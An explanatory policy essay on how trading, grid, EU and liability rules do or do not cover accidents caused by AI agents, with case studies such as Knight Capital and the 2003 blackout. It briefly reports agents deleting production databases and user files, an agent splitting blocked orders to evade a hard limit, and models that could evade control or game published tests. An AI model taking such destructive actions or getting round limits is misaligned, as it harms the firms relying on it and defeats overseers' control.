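One of the best documented trading accidents involved ordinary software. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update cost the brokerage Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated and issued an order against the firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

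1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The function belonged to a router, a program that splits each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to exchanges.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag, or software switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.
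4. On 1 August customers' orders arrived with the flag set. On the eighth server the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because nothing told it to stop.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors paid or received the wrong prices.

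Knight had several chances to catch the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit and couldn't stop the orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those too.

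The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure, the Market Access Rule, which had applied for about a year. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. In their review, they mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data when the market opened. It fixed that problem but didn't look for similar ones elsewhere.

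The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC didn't need to show that anyone wanted the harm or knew they were breaking a rule. The case shows that a law can clearly cover an accident without preventing it. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had cost Knight, so the prospect of such a loss is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

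### Limits that work without knowing the cause

The Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) applies to any broker or dealer with direct access to an exchange. The firm's systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The firm must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

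The financial controls must also be under the firm's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker that lets an AI agent trade can't leave the limits to the agent's vendor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry body that oversees US brokers. Its *Market Access Rule* criticises firms that rely on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work.

EU rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from the live one, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its use. Before the algorithm starts trading, the firm must limit the number and value of its orders, the positions it can take and the number of markets it can use. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. The firm also needs a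 "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. In an answer on the rules, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) called this functionality essential when an algorithm is "not behaving as expected".

These controls would have had very different effects on an error like Knight's. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so no single trade had to look suspicious.

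| Control | What it does | Likely effect on an error like Knight's |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | Blocks unusually large orders | Little, because each order could be small |
| Running total | Compares child orders with the parent order | Stops the excess orders almost at once |
| Execution throttle | Switches the system off after a set number of repetitions | Stops the orders early if the number is low enough |
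| Firm-wide capital limit | Rejects orders that would take the firm over its limit | Caps the position, and so the likely loss |
| Kill functionality | Cancels unexecuted orders | Leaves completed trades in place |

None of these controls depends on knowing why the software made the mistake. An agent that misread a decimal point would run into the same capital limit as Power Peg.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how supervisors should apply the rules. It isn't binding, but it deals with several problems that AI agents could cause:

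- Approval by a person doesn't take an agent outside the rules. If the agent chooses an order's price, timing or quantity, the trading is algorithmic even when a trader has to click "approve".
- Traders must not be able to get round a hard limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. An agent that treats a limit as an obstacle could easily try the same thing.
- Retraining a machine-learning component is a reason to consider new tests. So is replacing an outside provider. Small adjustments also need watching because they can add up to a large change.
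- A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance. It must be able to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent.

An investment firm may find some of these duties hard to meet when it uses an agent. The EU regulation requires methods that ensure an algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended way, but ordinary testing can't rule out an agent's rarest errors. A developer might also update its model without telling the firm, which then wouldn't know to repeat its tests. If a firm can't meet a requirement alone, ESMA allows it to deal with the requirement through a contract with its supplier, but the supplier has to agree. The pre-trade limits are therefore likely to be more useful against agent accidents than the testing rules.

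### A sell order that ignored the price

Limits at one firm don't always protect the market as a whole. On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together and reported their results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves took no position on the findings.

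According to the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a mutual fund company wanted to protect its shares against a further fall in an already unsettled market. At 2:32 p.m. it began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

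This created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200. This trading raised volume even though few investors wanted to buy, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using methods that took account of price and time.

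At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. Individual shares kept falling because many firms' trading systems had also paused automatically, leaving almost no buyers. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of minutes earlier.

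The algorithm followed its user's instructions. If an AI agent had carried out the same instructions, this would be an accident in which the mistake was in the task itself. A broker's limits might not have helped, because the fund did want to sell $4.1 billion of futures. The exchange's pause worked without anyone having to decide whether the seller had made a mistake. Regulators then introduced a five-minute pause for individual stocks whose price moved by 10% within five minutes.

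The cause is still disputed. *The Flash Crash*, a set of research slides based on trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, since they traded much as they had on the three previous days. In 2015 US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. So the crash may have been partly an accident and partly misuse.

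AI agents could create a similar problem without any single large seller. Suppose 100 firms each let an agent sell up to $50 million of shares a day, and all the agents run the same model. If that model misreads an inflation report, the agents could together sell $5 billion of shares while every firm stays within its limit. A pause on the exchange would help, but it would give firms only a few minutes to discover that they shared a faulty model. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could end up taking similar positions.

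### Financial supervision beyond the exchange

Trading limits apply to orders on a market, so they do not prevent an agent from paying a supplier twice or deleting a bank's customer records. But financial firms also have broader duties of supervision and record-keeping.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report covers AI agents for the first time. Its chapter on generative AI, *GenAI*, warns that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended or authorised. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than traditional supervision is designed for. If an obvious typing error turned an instruction into an order to sell a retired client's entire portfolio, a broker's employee would probably question it, but an agent might carry it out.

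*FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, describes FINRA's suggestions on monitoring, which include keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors. Such records would help an investigator work out what information an agent had before an accident. But FINRA's own report describes risks and good practice without adding legal duties, and it is addressed to brokers, not to the companies that train the models.

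The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to manage the risks of their computer systems, test those systems and report major incidents to their supervisors. An incident can be any unplanned event that damages data or interrupts a service, even without an attacker. A bank whose agent accidentally deleted its live customer database would have to report the deletion if the effects were serious enough.

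DORA also requires financial firms to include certain rights in their contracts with technology suppliers, and European supervisors directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This oversight is mainly about whether important services stay available and secure. A supervisor could ask a cloud company about a model it hosts, but DORA doesn't limit how often the model may make mistakes such as deleting the wrong file.

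### The blackout of August 2003

Electricity is a clearer example of how accident rules come about, because the United States made its grid standards mandatory after a major blackout. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

A joint US–Canadian task force found that the trouble began in Ohio, in the network of the utility FirstEnergy. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working without any sign of failure, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the network was normal. Between 3:05 and 3:41 three major transmission lines shut down after touching trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. People phoned the control room about unusual conditions, but the operators didn't understand how serious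 the situation was until it was too late to contain it.

The regional coordinator, now called MISO, should have provided a second check. But one of its analysts had switched off the automatic trigger for a program that estimates the state of the network so that he could correct some bad data. He fixed the data but forgot to switch the trigger back on. For much of the afternoon, neither organisation had an accurate picture of the network.

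Shortly after 4:05 another large line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region within minutes. Protective relays, which disconnect equipment when they detect dangerous conditions, helped spread it. When a relay disconnects a line, the power moves to other lines and may overload them. A stock exchange can usually stop trading for five seconds without making matters worse, but a power network can't stop in the same way.

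The operators had no reason to intervene because their information was wrong, as in the variant of the switching-order case with the faulty display. A dispatcher meant to catch an agent's errors may likewise rely on the same data as the agent.

### Mandatory standards for the grid

In 2003 the reliability standards for the North American grid were voluntary. The task force found that FirstEnergy had violated several of them, but nobody could fine it. Congress changed this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) now writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The first set became mandatory in the United States in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

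Several current requirements correspond closely to what went wrong in Ohio:

- A transmission operator must have a monitor that warns its staff if the alarm software itself fails.
- It must make sure that someone assesses the state of its network at least every 30 minutes.
- The people who run the network in real time must hold a NERC certificate.
- Owners of major lines must keep trees away from them.

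Some of these would help in the switching-order case regardless of what caused the cancellations. A new assessment within half an hour might show that the planned load transfers hadn't happened and that some lines were close to their limits. But lines can overload faster than that, and the assessment could miss the problem if the utility's software recorded the cancelled work as finished. The certificates are hard to apply to AI. An agent can't hold one, but a certified operator could let an agent do much of the work and approve its decisions with little scrutiny.

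The standards apply to users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, which is mainly large power stations and high-voltage lines. They don't cover most local distribution networks, where states set the rules. A company that trains the model behind a switching agent is none of these, so it has no duty under the standards. The utility would be responsible for a violation, even if a change in the model caused it.

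More specific advice on AI is voluntary. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for important decisions and to prepare for the AI to fail, and they warn against using large language models to make safety decisions. A utility that followed this advice would be unlikely to let an agent cancel live switching orders without a check, but CISA can't fine a utility for allowing it.

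### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general accident rule for AI, although it covers only certain uses. One of its "high-risk" categories is AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for this category were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

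A switching agent may not count as a safety component. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines one partly as a component whose failure endangers people or property, which fits an agent that can black out a region. But a recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, such as systems for monitoring water pressure. A utility could argue that its agent handles ordinary operations and isn't meant to protect anything. The definition in the binding text should carry more weight than the recital, but a court might read the two together.

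The Act addresses accidents directly if the agent is high-risk. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It must identify foreseeable risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy and robustness. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it.

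The provider of the high-risk system need not be the developer of the model. Suppose a utility buys access to a general-purpose agent that its developer never intended for power networks, and assigns it to live switching orders. Because this changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the utility can become the provider and take on the heavier duties. The model's developer must still tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, which helps but is much less than a duty to make the switching agent safe.

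ESMA notes that the Act doesn't currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is open to annual review. Trading rules already require testing and limits, which narrows the gap. The gap is larger for an agent that edits code or tidies a company's files, because that work is usually neither classified as high-risk nor covered by a specialised rule.

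### Who pays after an accident

Where no safety rule applies, the injured party may still be able to sue. The possibility of paying damages can encourage care without a regulator having to predict each kind of accident. However, the main ways to get compensation are limited when an agent damages business data.

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. A deployer that gave an agent the right to delete its customers' records and kept no backup would be an obvious defendant. A case against the model's developer would be harder, because the developer could say that it had warned users about errors, that it never knew about the records, and that the deployer could have prevented the loss by restricting the agent's permissions. The claimant would also need evidence about the model that only the developer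 is likely to have.

Courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for financial losses, such as missed sales, without injury or property damage. They have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. Businesses therefore tend to rely on their contracts, but software contracts often exclude lost profits and limit damages to roughly the past year's fees. If a company pays $20,000 a year for an agent and loses $2 million when the agent deletes its records, it could recover at most 1% of its loss under such a contract.

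Physical injury doesn't guarantee compensation either. Julius Strauss fell on a dark staircase in his apartment building during the 1977 New York blackout and sued the power company, Con Edison. Courts had already found Con Edison grossly negligent for the blackout in another case. But New York's highest court rejected Strauss's claim in 1985 because his landlord, not Strauss, had the contract for electricity on the stairs. The judges worried about exposing a utility to claims from millions of people, and a blackout caused by an AI agent would raise the same concern.

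### What the new product liability rules leave out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes some of these claims easier. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who is harmed has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract.

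The Directive also covers makers of defective components, so a developer that supplies the model inside another company's agent may also be liable. Few other accident rules can apply directly to a model's developer. But only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of loss.

| Loss an agent causes | Can the person or company claim under the Directive? |
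|---|---|
| Someone suffers a physical injury | Yes |
| Someone's private photographs disappear | Yes |
| A company's customer database disappears | No, because the victim is a company and the data are professional |
| A self-employed designer's work files disappear | No, because the data are professional |
| A traveller loses a booking but suffers no other harm | No, because the loss is purely financial |

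Where the answer is "yes", the claimant must still prove a defect and the damage. The exclusion for professional data is wide because it also covers data that someone uses both privately and for work. Lecture notes like those Claude deleted in Chicago would probably fall outside the Directive, even though they belonged to a person, not a company.

If PocketOS were a European company and a defective agent had permanently deleted its database, neither PocketOS nor the car rental businesses that lost their bookings could claim under the Directive. The rental businesses would rely on their contracts with PocketOS, and PocketOS on its contracts with its tool and hosting suppliers. Both could also sue for negligence under national law, but they would face the obstacles already described. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make some fault-based claims about AI easier to prove,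 but withdrew it in 2025.

### Who carries each duty

In most of these rules, the deployer bears the main responsibility for preventing an accident.

| Rules | Main responsibility | Duty of a company that only develops the model |
|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | Broker or dealer | None |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firm | None, except by contract |
| DORA | Financial firm | Usually only by contract, unless supervisors designate it as critical |
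| NERC standards | Users, owners and operators of the bulk power system | None |
| EU high-risk rules | Provider and deployer of the system | To supply information about the model |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including makers of components | To compensate people for certain losses if the model is defective |
| Negligence | Anyone who owed a duty and failed to take reasonable care | Possible, but hard to establish for financial loss |

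There are good reasons to make the deployer responsible. A broker decides how much an agent can trade, and a utility decides whether its agent can cancel live orders. The model's developer may not know about either decision. If a regulator held the developer responsible for every such choice, deployers would have less reason to restrict permissions or keep backups.

However, the deployer usually can't inspect the model's training or see whether other customers have had the same accident. A large bank may be able to demand this information in a contract, but a small software company normally has to accept the standard terms. The rules for deployers also apply to each company separately, so they can miss a fault that causes modest losses at thousands of companies on the same day.

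Some other sectors, including aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, also have strong accident rules. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive requires many energy, transport and cloud companies to manage risks to their systems from any source, including human error and system failure. It generally exempts small companies outside certain categories. The directive might apply to a large cloud provider whose storage an agent can delete, but it doesn't require a customer that rents the storage to test its agent.

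The known deletions mostly happened where few such rules apply. No safety rule like those for brokers or power companies seems to have required PocketOS to limit its agent's permissions, or Replit to keep its agent away from the production database. Data protection laws can require a company to guard personal records against accidental loss, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does so explicitly. But these laws protect the people the records describe, so they wouldn't help a company that lost its source code or a television producer whose finished season disappeared.

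## Why frontier duties leave out accidents, and what including them would take

When California's legislators passed SB 53, they had a September 2025 staff analysis that described AI accidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that a model can malfunction and cause harm while people use it as intended. It lists unreliability among the risks that had already had real effects, and warns that a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt healthcare or finance. The committee didn't say why the bill's list of harms leaves out ordinary errors, so any explanation has to combine a few documented motives with inference. California's reasons matter most because New York and Illinois later copied its definitions.

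### Reasons on the record

The clearest documented reason is marginal risk, the danger a new technology adds to what older technologies already made possible. Governor Newsom's working group had advised policymakers to focus on it, and the committee used it to justify the list. Making a biological weapon or launching a large cyberattack used to take expert knowledge, which a frontier model might now supply. Frontier models might also commit crimes or evade control with little human prompting, which earlier software couldn't do.

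Deleting the wrong database doesn't look like a new danger by this standard, because any badly written script can do it. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million without an AI agent. But whether an agent adds danger depends on what the deployer would have used instead. An ordinary program would have accepted the utility's list of switching orders only in the format its programmer specified, and a person would have handled lists in other formats. An agent accepts almost any list, so the utility can give it the whole job, including lists it will misread. Nobody has published a comparison of agents with people doing the same work, so it is unknown whether agents add to the total number of accidents.

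The same committee had noticed a problem with this kind of test a year earlier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) discusses a draft that covered a harm only if it would be much harder to cause without the model. Staff pointed out that a robot on a stabbing spree might escape the bill, because its maker could have used a knife instead. The bill's author and sponsors said they had only meant to exclude information people could easily find elsewhere, and the committee narrowed the exemption accordingly. The objection applies equally to accidents, since the agent's blackout does the same damage even if a careless clerk could also have cancelled the live orders.

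*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review from the University of Oxford and other institutions, also notes that AI companies measure marginal risk against different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is allowed to be slightly riskier than the one before, total risk can grow without any single release looking unacceptable. Ten releases that each raise the accident rate by 5% would together raise it by 63%.

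The committee also recorded political compromise, writing that SB 53 had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, the bill's backers gave up independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excluded falls in the value of equity, and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. Several of these changes make the law less useful for accidents. But the committee's account contains no sign that anyone proposed covering ordinary errors and then gave that up as a concession.

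A short list was therefore plausibly easier to enact, but the main obstacle was Newsom's veto of SB 1047, not votes in the legislature. SB 1047, which had a broader list, passed the Senate 32 to 1, and SB 53 passed it 37 to 0. Newsom objected partly that SB 1047 ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions. That is an argument for regulating deployments, an approach well suited to accidents, but SB 53 still placed its duties on developers.

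Existing company practices were probably another influence. Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. Those companies' frameworks had no thresholds for accidental harm, so a law based on them would naturally have the same gap. This explanation for the gap is an inference, since Anthropic didn't discuss accidents in the part of its letter that the committee reproduced.

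### Reasons that have to be inferred

Before release, a developer can ask a model for help with a weapon and have experts judge the answers, but it can't check the backups of every company that will later use the model. SB 53 fits pre-release tests of what a model can do, because it requires large developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues observe that frontier companies generally use such thresholds as a proxy for risk, whereas older safety-critical industries estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider the thresholds poorly suited to risks that a model's performance alone doesn't reveal. Their example is harm to fundamental rights, but the point also applies to accidents.

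Accidents and misuse differ only in degree, though. The danger from a model that writes malware also depends on who can use it and how well the targets defend themselves. And a developer can test for destructive errors in a standard setting, as the Princeton group did with its simulated airline.

A more persuasive reason is that the deployer can often prevent an accident with the least work. An engineer at the utility could remove the agent's right to cancel live orders in an afternoon, while the developer would have to make the model read every possible list correctly. In a related argument against SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce said that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer can't foresee every use. No user intends an accident, so this argument doesn't settle who should be responsible for one.

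But the deployer isn't always the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply. Suppose a fault in a model costs each of 5,000 companies $20,000, and guarding against it would cost each company $30,000. No company would pay for the protection, and together they would lose $100 million. If the developer could correct the fault for $1 million, it would be by far the better party to act.

Customers also give developers a reason to reduce errors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists concerns about reliability and security among the main obstacles to agent adoption. A company that sells an error-prone agent should therefore lose business. But buyers can't easily detect an error that happens once in a million tasks, and some of the harm may fall on other people.

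Suppose an agent saves the utility $1 million a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing the $2 billion blackout. If the utility would have to pay only $50 million of that loss, its expected cost is $500,000 a year, so it would keep the agent even though the expected cost to everyone is $20 million a year.

Finally, legislators may have thought accidents too small. In 2024 the committee presented SB 1047 as a response to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". A deleted database is minor by comparison, and none of the agent accidents described in earlier sections comes near $1 billion in damage. This reasoning is less convincing for common-mode failure, which the committee itself described in its warning about healthcare and finance.

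### What a clean test record can prove

If legislators did want developers to show that accidents are unlikely, the most obvious evidence would be a long series of tests without a destructive error. Suppose each independent run has the same probability *p* of such an error. The chance of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

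*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

A developer therefore needs about 300,000 runs without an error to show that the error rate is below one in 100,000. If one run fails, the developer needs about 474,000 runs. The table compares a utility that gives its agent 20 lists a day with the earlier example fleet, which does 500,000 tasks a day.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 20 runs a day | Time at 500,000 runs a day |
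|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 days | 9 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 41 years | 14 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 411 years | 6 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 411,000 years | 16 years |

No single utility could collect this evidence for very low rates, but a developer could run many tests in simulation. At an assumed 50 cents a run, 300,000 runs would cost $150,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford for one well-defined job. The harder problem is that the calculation depends on conditions that agents often violate:

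- The runs must be independent. If the agent always misreads certain lists, running 1,000 different lists 300 times each gives only 1,000 chances to find a bad one. The upper bound on the share of bad lists is then 0.3%, however many times the tester repeats them.
- The tests must resemble the real work. A perfect record on lists that state their time zone is no evidence about lists that omit it.
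- The system must stay the same. A new model, new instructions or information that the agent has stored in its memory can all change the error rate.
- The tester must notice every failure, which requires knowing the correct result for each run.

Software engineers faced similar limits long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that, with no other evidence, the chance of *m* more runs without failures after *n* clean ones is roughly *n* ÷ (*n* + *m*). So after 10,000 clean lists, the utility would have only about an even chance of getting through the next 10,000 without an error. Other evidence, such as an analysis of the design, can improve those odds, but they doubted that it could justify confidence in extremely low failure rates.

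Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two programs only if the programs fail independently. Confirming independence at very low failure rates would take as much testing as measuring the combined system's failure rate directly.

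Aviation has the best-known target of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Demonstrating this by testing alone would require 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for about 340 years. Manufacturers instead combine measured failure rates of physical parts with an analysis of how the parts work together. For software, regulators rely largely on a disciplined development process in which engineers trace the code back to written requirements. Nobody writes such requirements for a language model's behaviour, so developers can't simply adopt the same method.

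### A safety case for the switching agent

A developer can't show that its model will be safe in every job, but a deployer may be able to show that one agent is acceptably safe in one job. A safety case sets out that argument and its evidence. Suppose the utility restricts its agent to cancelling expired switching orders, using one model version and one list format. Its safety case might contain these claims:

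| Claim | Evidence | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent selects a live order on at most 1 list in 1,000 | 3,000 clean runs on different, realistic lists | The model and the lists |
| The account can't cancel an order before its recorded expiry time | Code review and attempts to cancel live orders | The surroundings |
| A dispatcher confirms each cancellation and can see which work depends on it | Trials with deliberately planted errors | The surroundings |
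| A cancelled order can be restored for an hour before the cancellation takes effect | Recovery drills | The surroundings |
| Staff can stop the agent without its cooperation | Drills while the agent is working | The surroundings |
| Nobody changes the model, instructions or list format without new tests | Version records and a contract with the developer | Both |

With these safeguards, the model no longer has to be nearly perfect. Suppose it selects a live order on 1 list in 1,000, the software check misses 1 such error in 100, the dispatcher misses 1 in 5, and nobody restores the order in time in 1 case in 10. If these failures are independent, a wrong cancellation takes effect on 1 list in 5 million, or about once every 685 years at 20 lists a day. Confirming that rate by direct testing would take 15 million clean runs.

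The assumption that the safeguards fail independently could easily be wrong, as Butler and Finelli warned. If the utility's database also omits the time zone, the software check and the dispatcher's screen may both repeat the agent's error. The only safeguard left would then be the chance to restore the order, and a wrong cancellation would take effect on 1 list in 10,000, or about once every 16 months. The most valuable test might therefore be to give all the safeguards the same faulty list and see whether any of them catches it.

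Even once in 685 years may be too often. If every such failure caused the $2 billion blackout, the expected loss would be about $2.9 million a year. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard from other industries under which operators must reduce risk to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable". By that standard, the utility should spend $50,000 to check expiry times against a second source if doing so would prevent even a small part of that loss. The standard depends on whether the utility has taken reasonable precautions, which is easier to demonstrate than an exact accident rate.

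Stopping the agent is simpler here than in many other jobs because it only cancels orders, so the remaining orders stay in force. Casper and Mindermann's companion report on agents recommends stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning and monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. It also notes that stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and assigns responsibility for reversing the effects to whoever controls the agent's environment.

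The dispatcher's confirmation is the weakest of the safeguards. Anthropic and Perplexity both told US officials that people who see many confirmation prompts begin to approve them without scrutiny, according to Casper and Mindermann. If one list in 1,000 is bad, the dispatcher would see an error only once every 50 days, so an assumed miss rate of 1 in 5 could be optimistic. But Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted agents more often, even though they approved more actions automatically. Microsoft suggests sending people only uncertain or high-impact actions. The utility's software could flag any order that current work depends on, without relying on the agent to judge its own uncertainty.

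The developer and the utility would each need evidence from the other. The developer could publish test results for common jobs, describe known weaknesses, keep old versions available and announce changes, but it couldn't show that the utility's account has the right limits. Ziosi and colleagues warn that there is no standard way to list who is responsible where one company's system connects to another's. The missing time zone occurs at such a connection, because the utility supplies the list and the model interprets it.

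Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone examines the danger honestly. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A utility that had already bought its switching agent might assume the same about the agent.

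The evidence that Casper and Mindermann's recommendations work is also weak. They collected practices that companies, researchers and standards bodies use or recommend, and call their findings exploratory. Agreement among these groups suggests that the safeguards are sensible, but it doesn't show how many accidents the safeguards prevent.

### Proposals for accident duties

The smallest legal change would be to require developers to publish reliability profiles. SB 53 already requires a report when a developer releases a frontier model, and legislators could add test results for a few common jobs to that report. A profile might give the rate of unrequested irreversible actions, their severity, and how much the results vary between runs. Deployers could then consider more than average accuracy when choosing a model.

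Developers could game such a profile by training on the published tests, so independent testers would need tasks that the developer hasn't seen. A model could also get a perfect score by asking permission before every step, which would shift the burden to its users and encourage approval fatigue. The profile would have to report how often the model asks for help. Even an accurate profile would describe the model only in the test environment, so a utility would still need its own safety case.

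Another proposal is to require stronger evidence as an agent gets more autonomy. Casper and Mindermann recommend release criteria that depend on how autonomous an agent is, what it can do and how sensitive its work is. For example, a company could let an agent only make suggestions at first, allow reversible actions after 300 clean runs, and consider irreversible ones after 3,000. Amazon Web Services has proposed a system that automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event, and it could do the same after a destructive error.

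This approach has the advantage of making an agent earn its permissions, but the agent's record can mislead. If a supervisor quietly corrects mistakes during the trial period, the record will show fewer mistakes than the agent made. Restarting the count after every model update could also discourage companies from switching to a safer model. And companies could describe an agent as supervised just because someone clicks "approve". Ziosi and colleagues note that classification schemes in general are open to this kind of strategic behaviour.

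Mandatory accident reporting would do the most to fill the gap in the evidence. Newsom's working group recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and SB 53 does this for a narrow set of incidents. To cover accidents, the duty would have to include deployers, who would need to report both the accidents and the number of tasks in which their agents could do something irreversible.

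Business groups complained that even SB 53's 15-day deadline might be too short to establish the facts. A wider duty would cost more, and a company that feared lawsuits might avoid investigating its own accidents. Legislators could reduce these problems by requiring reports only of serious accidents, such as those that cause losses above $1 million or interrupt an essential service, and accepting confidential reports of smaller accidents and near misses. They would then miss some information about common faults that cause modest losses at many companies.

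Certification would go further by having an outsider check the evidence. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers, starting in 2028, to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. For accidents, certifying the deployment would make more sense, because a certificate for the model wouldn't establish whether the utility's account can cancel live orders.

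Certifying every agent would be expensive. A $200,000 inspection costs little compared with a regional blackout, but a small software company might pay more for it than its agent saves. Limiting certification to critical infrastructure would avoid most of this cost, though it would leave out companies like PocketOS. A certificate could also go out of date whenever the model or its permissions changed, so Casper and Mindermann treat approval as needing continual reassessment.

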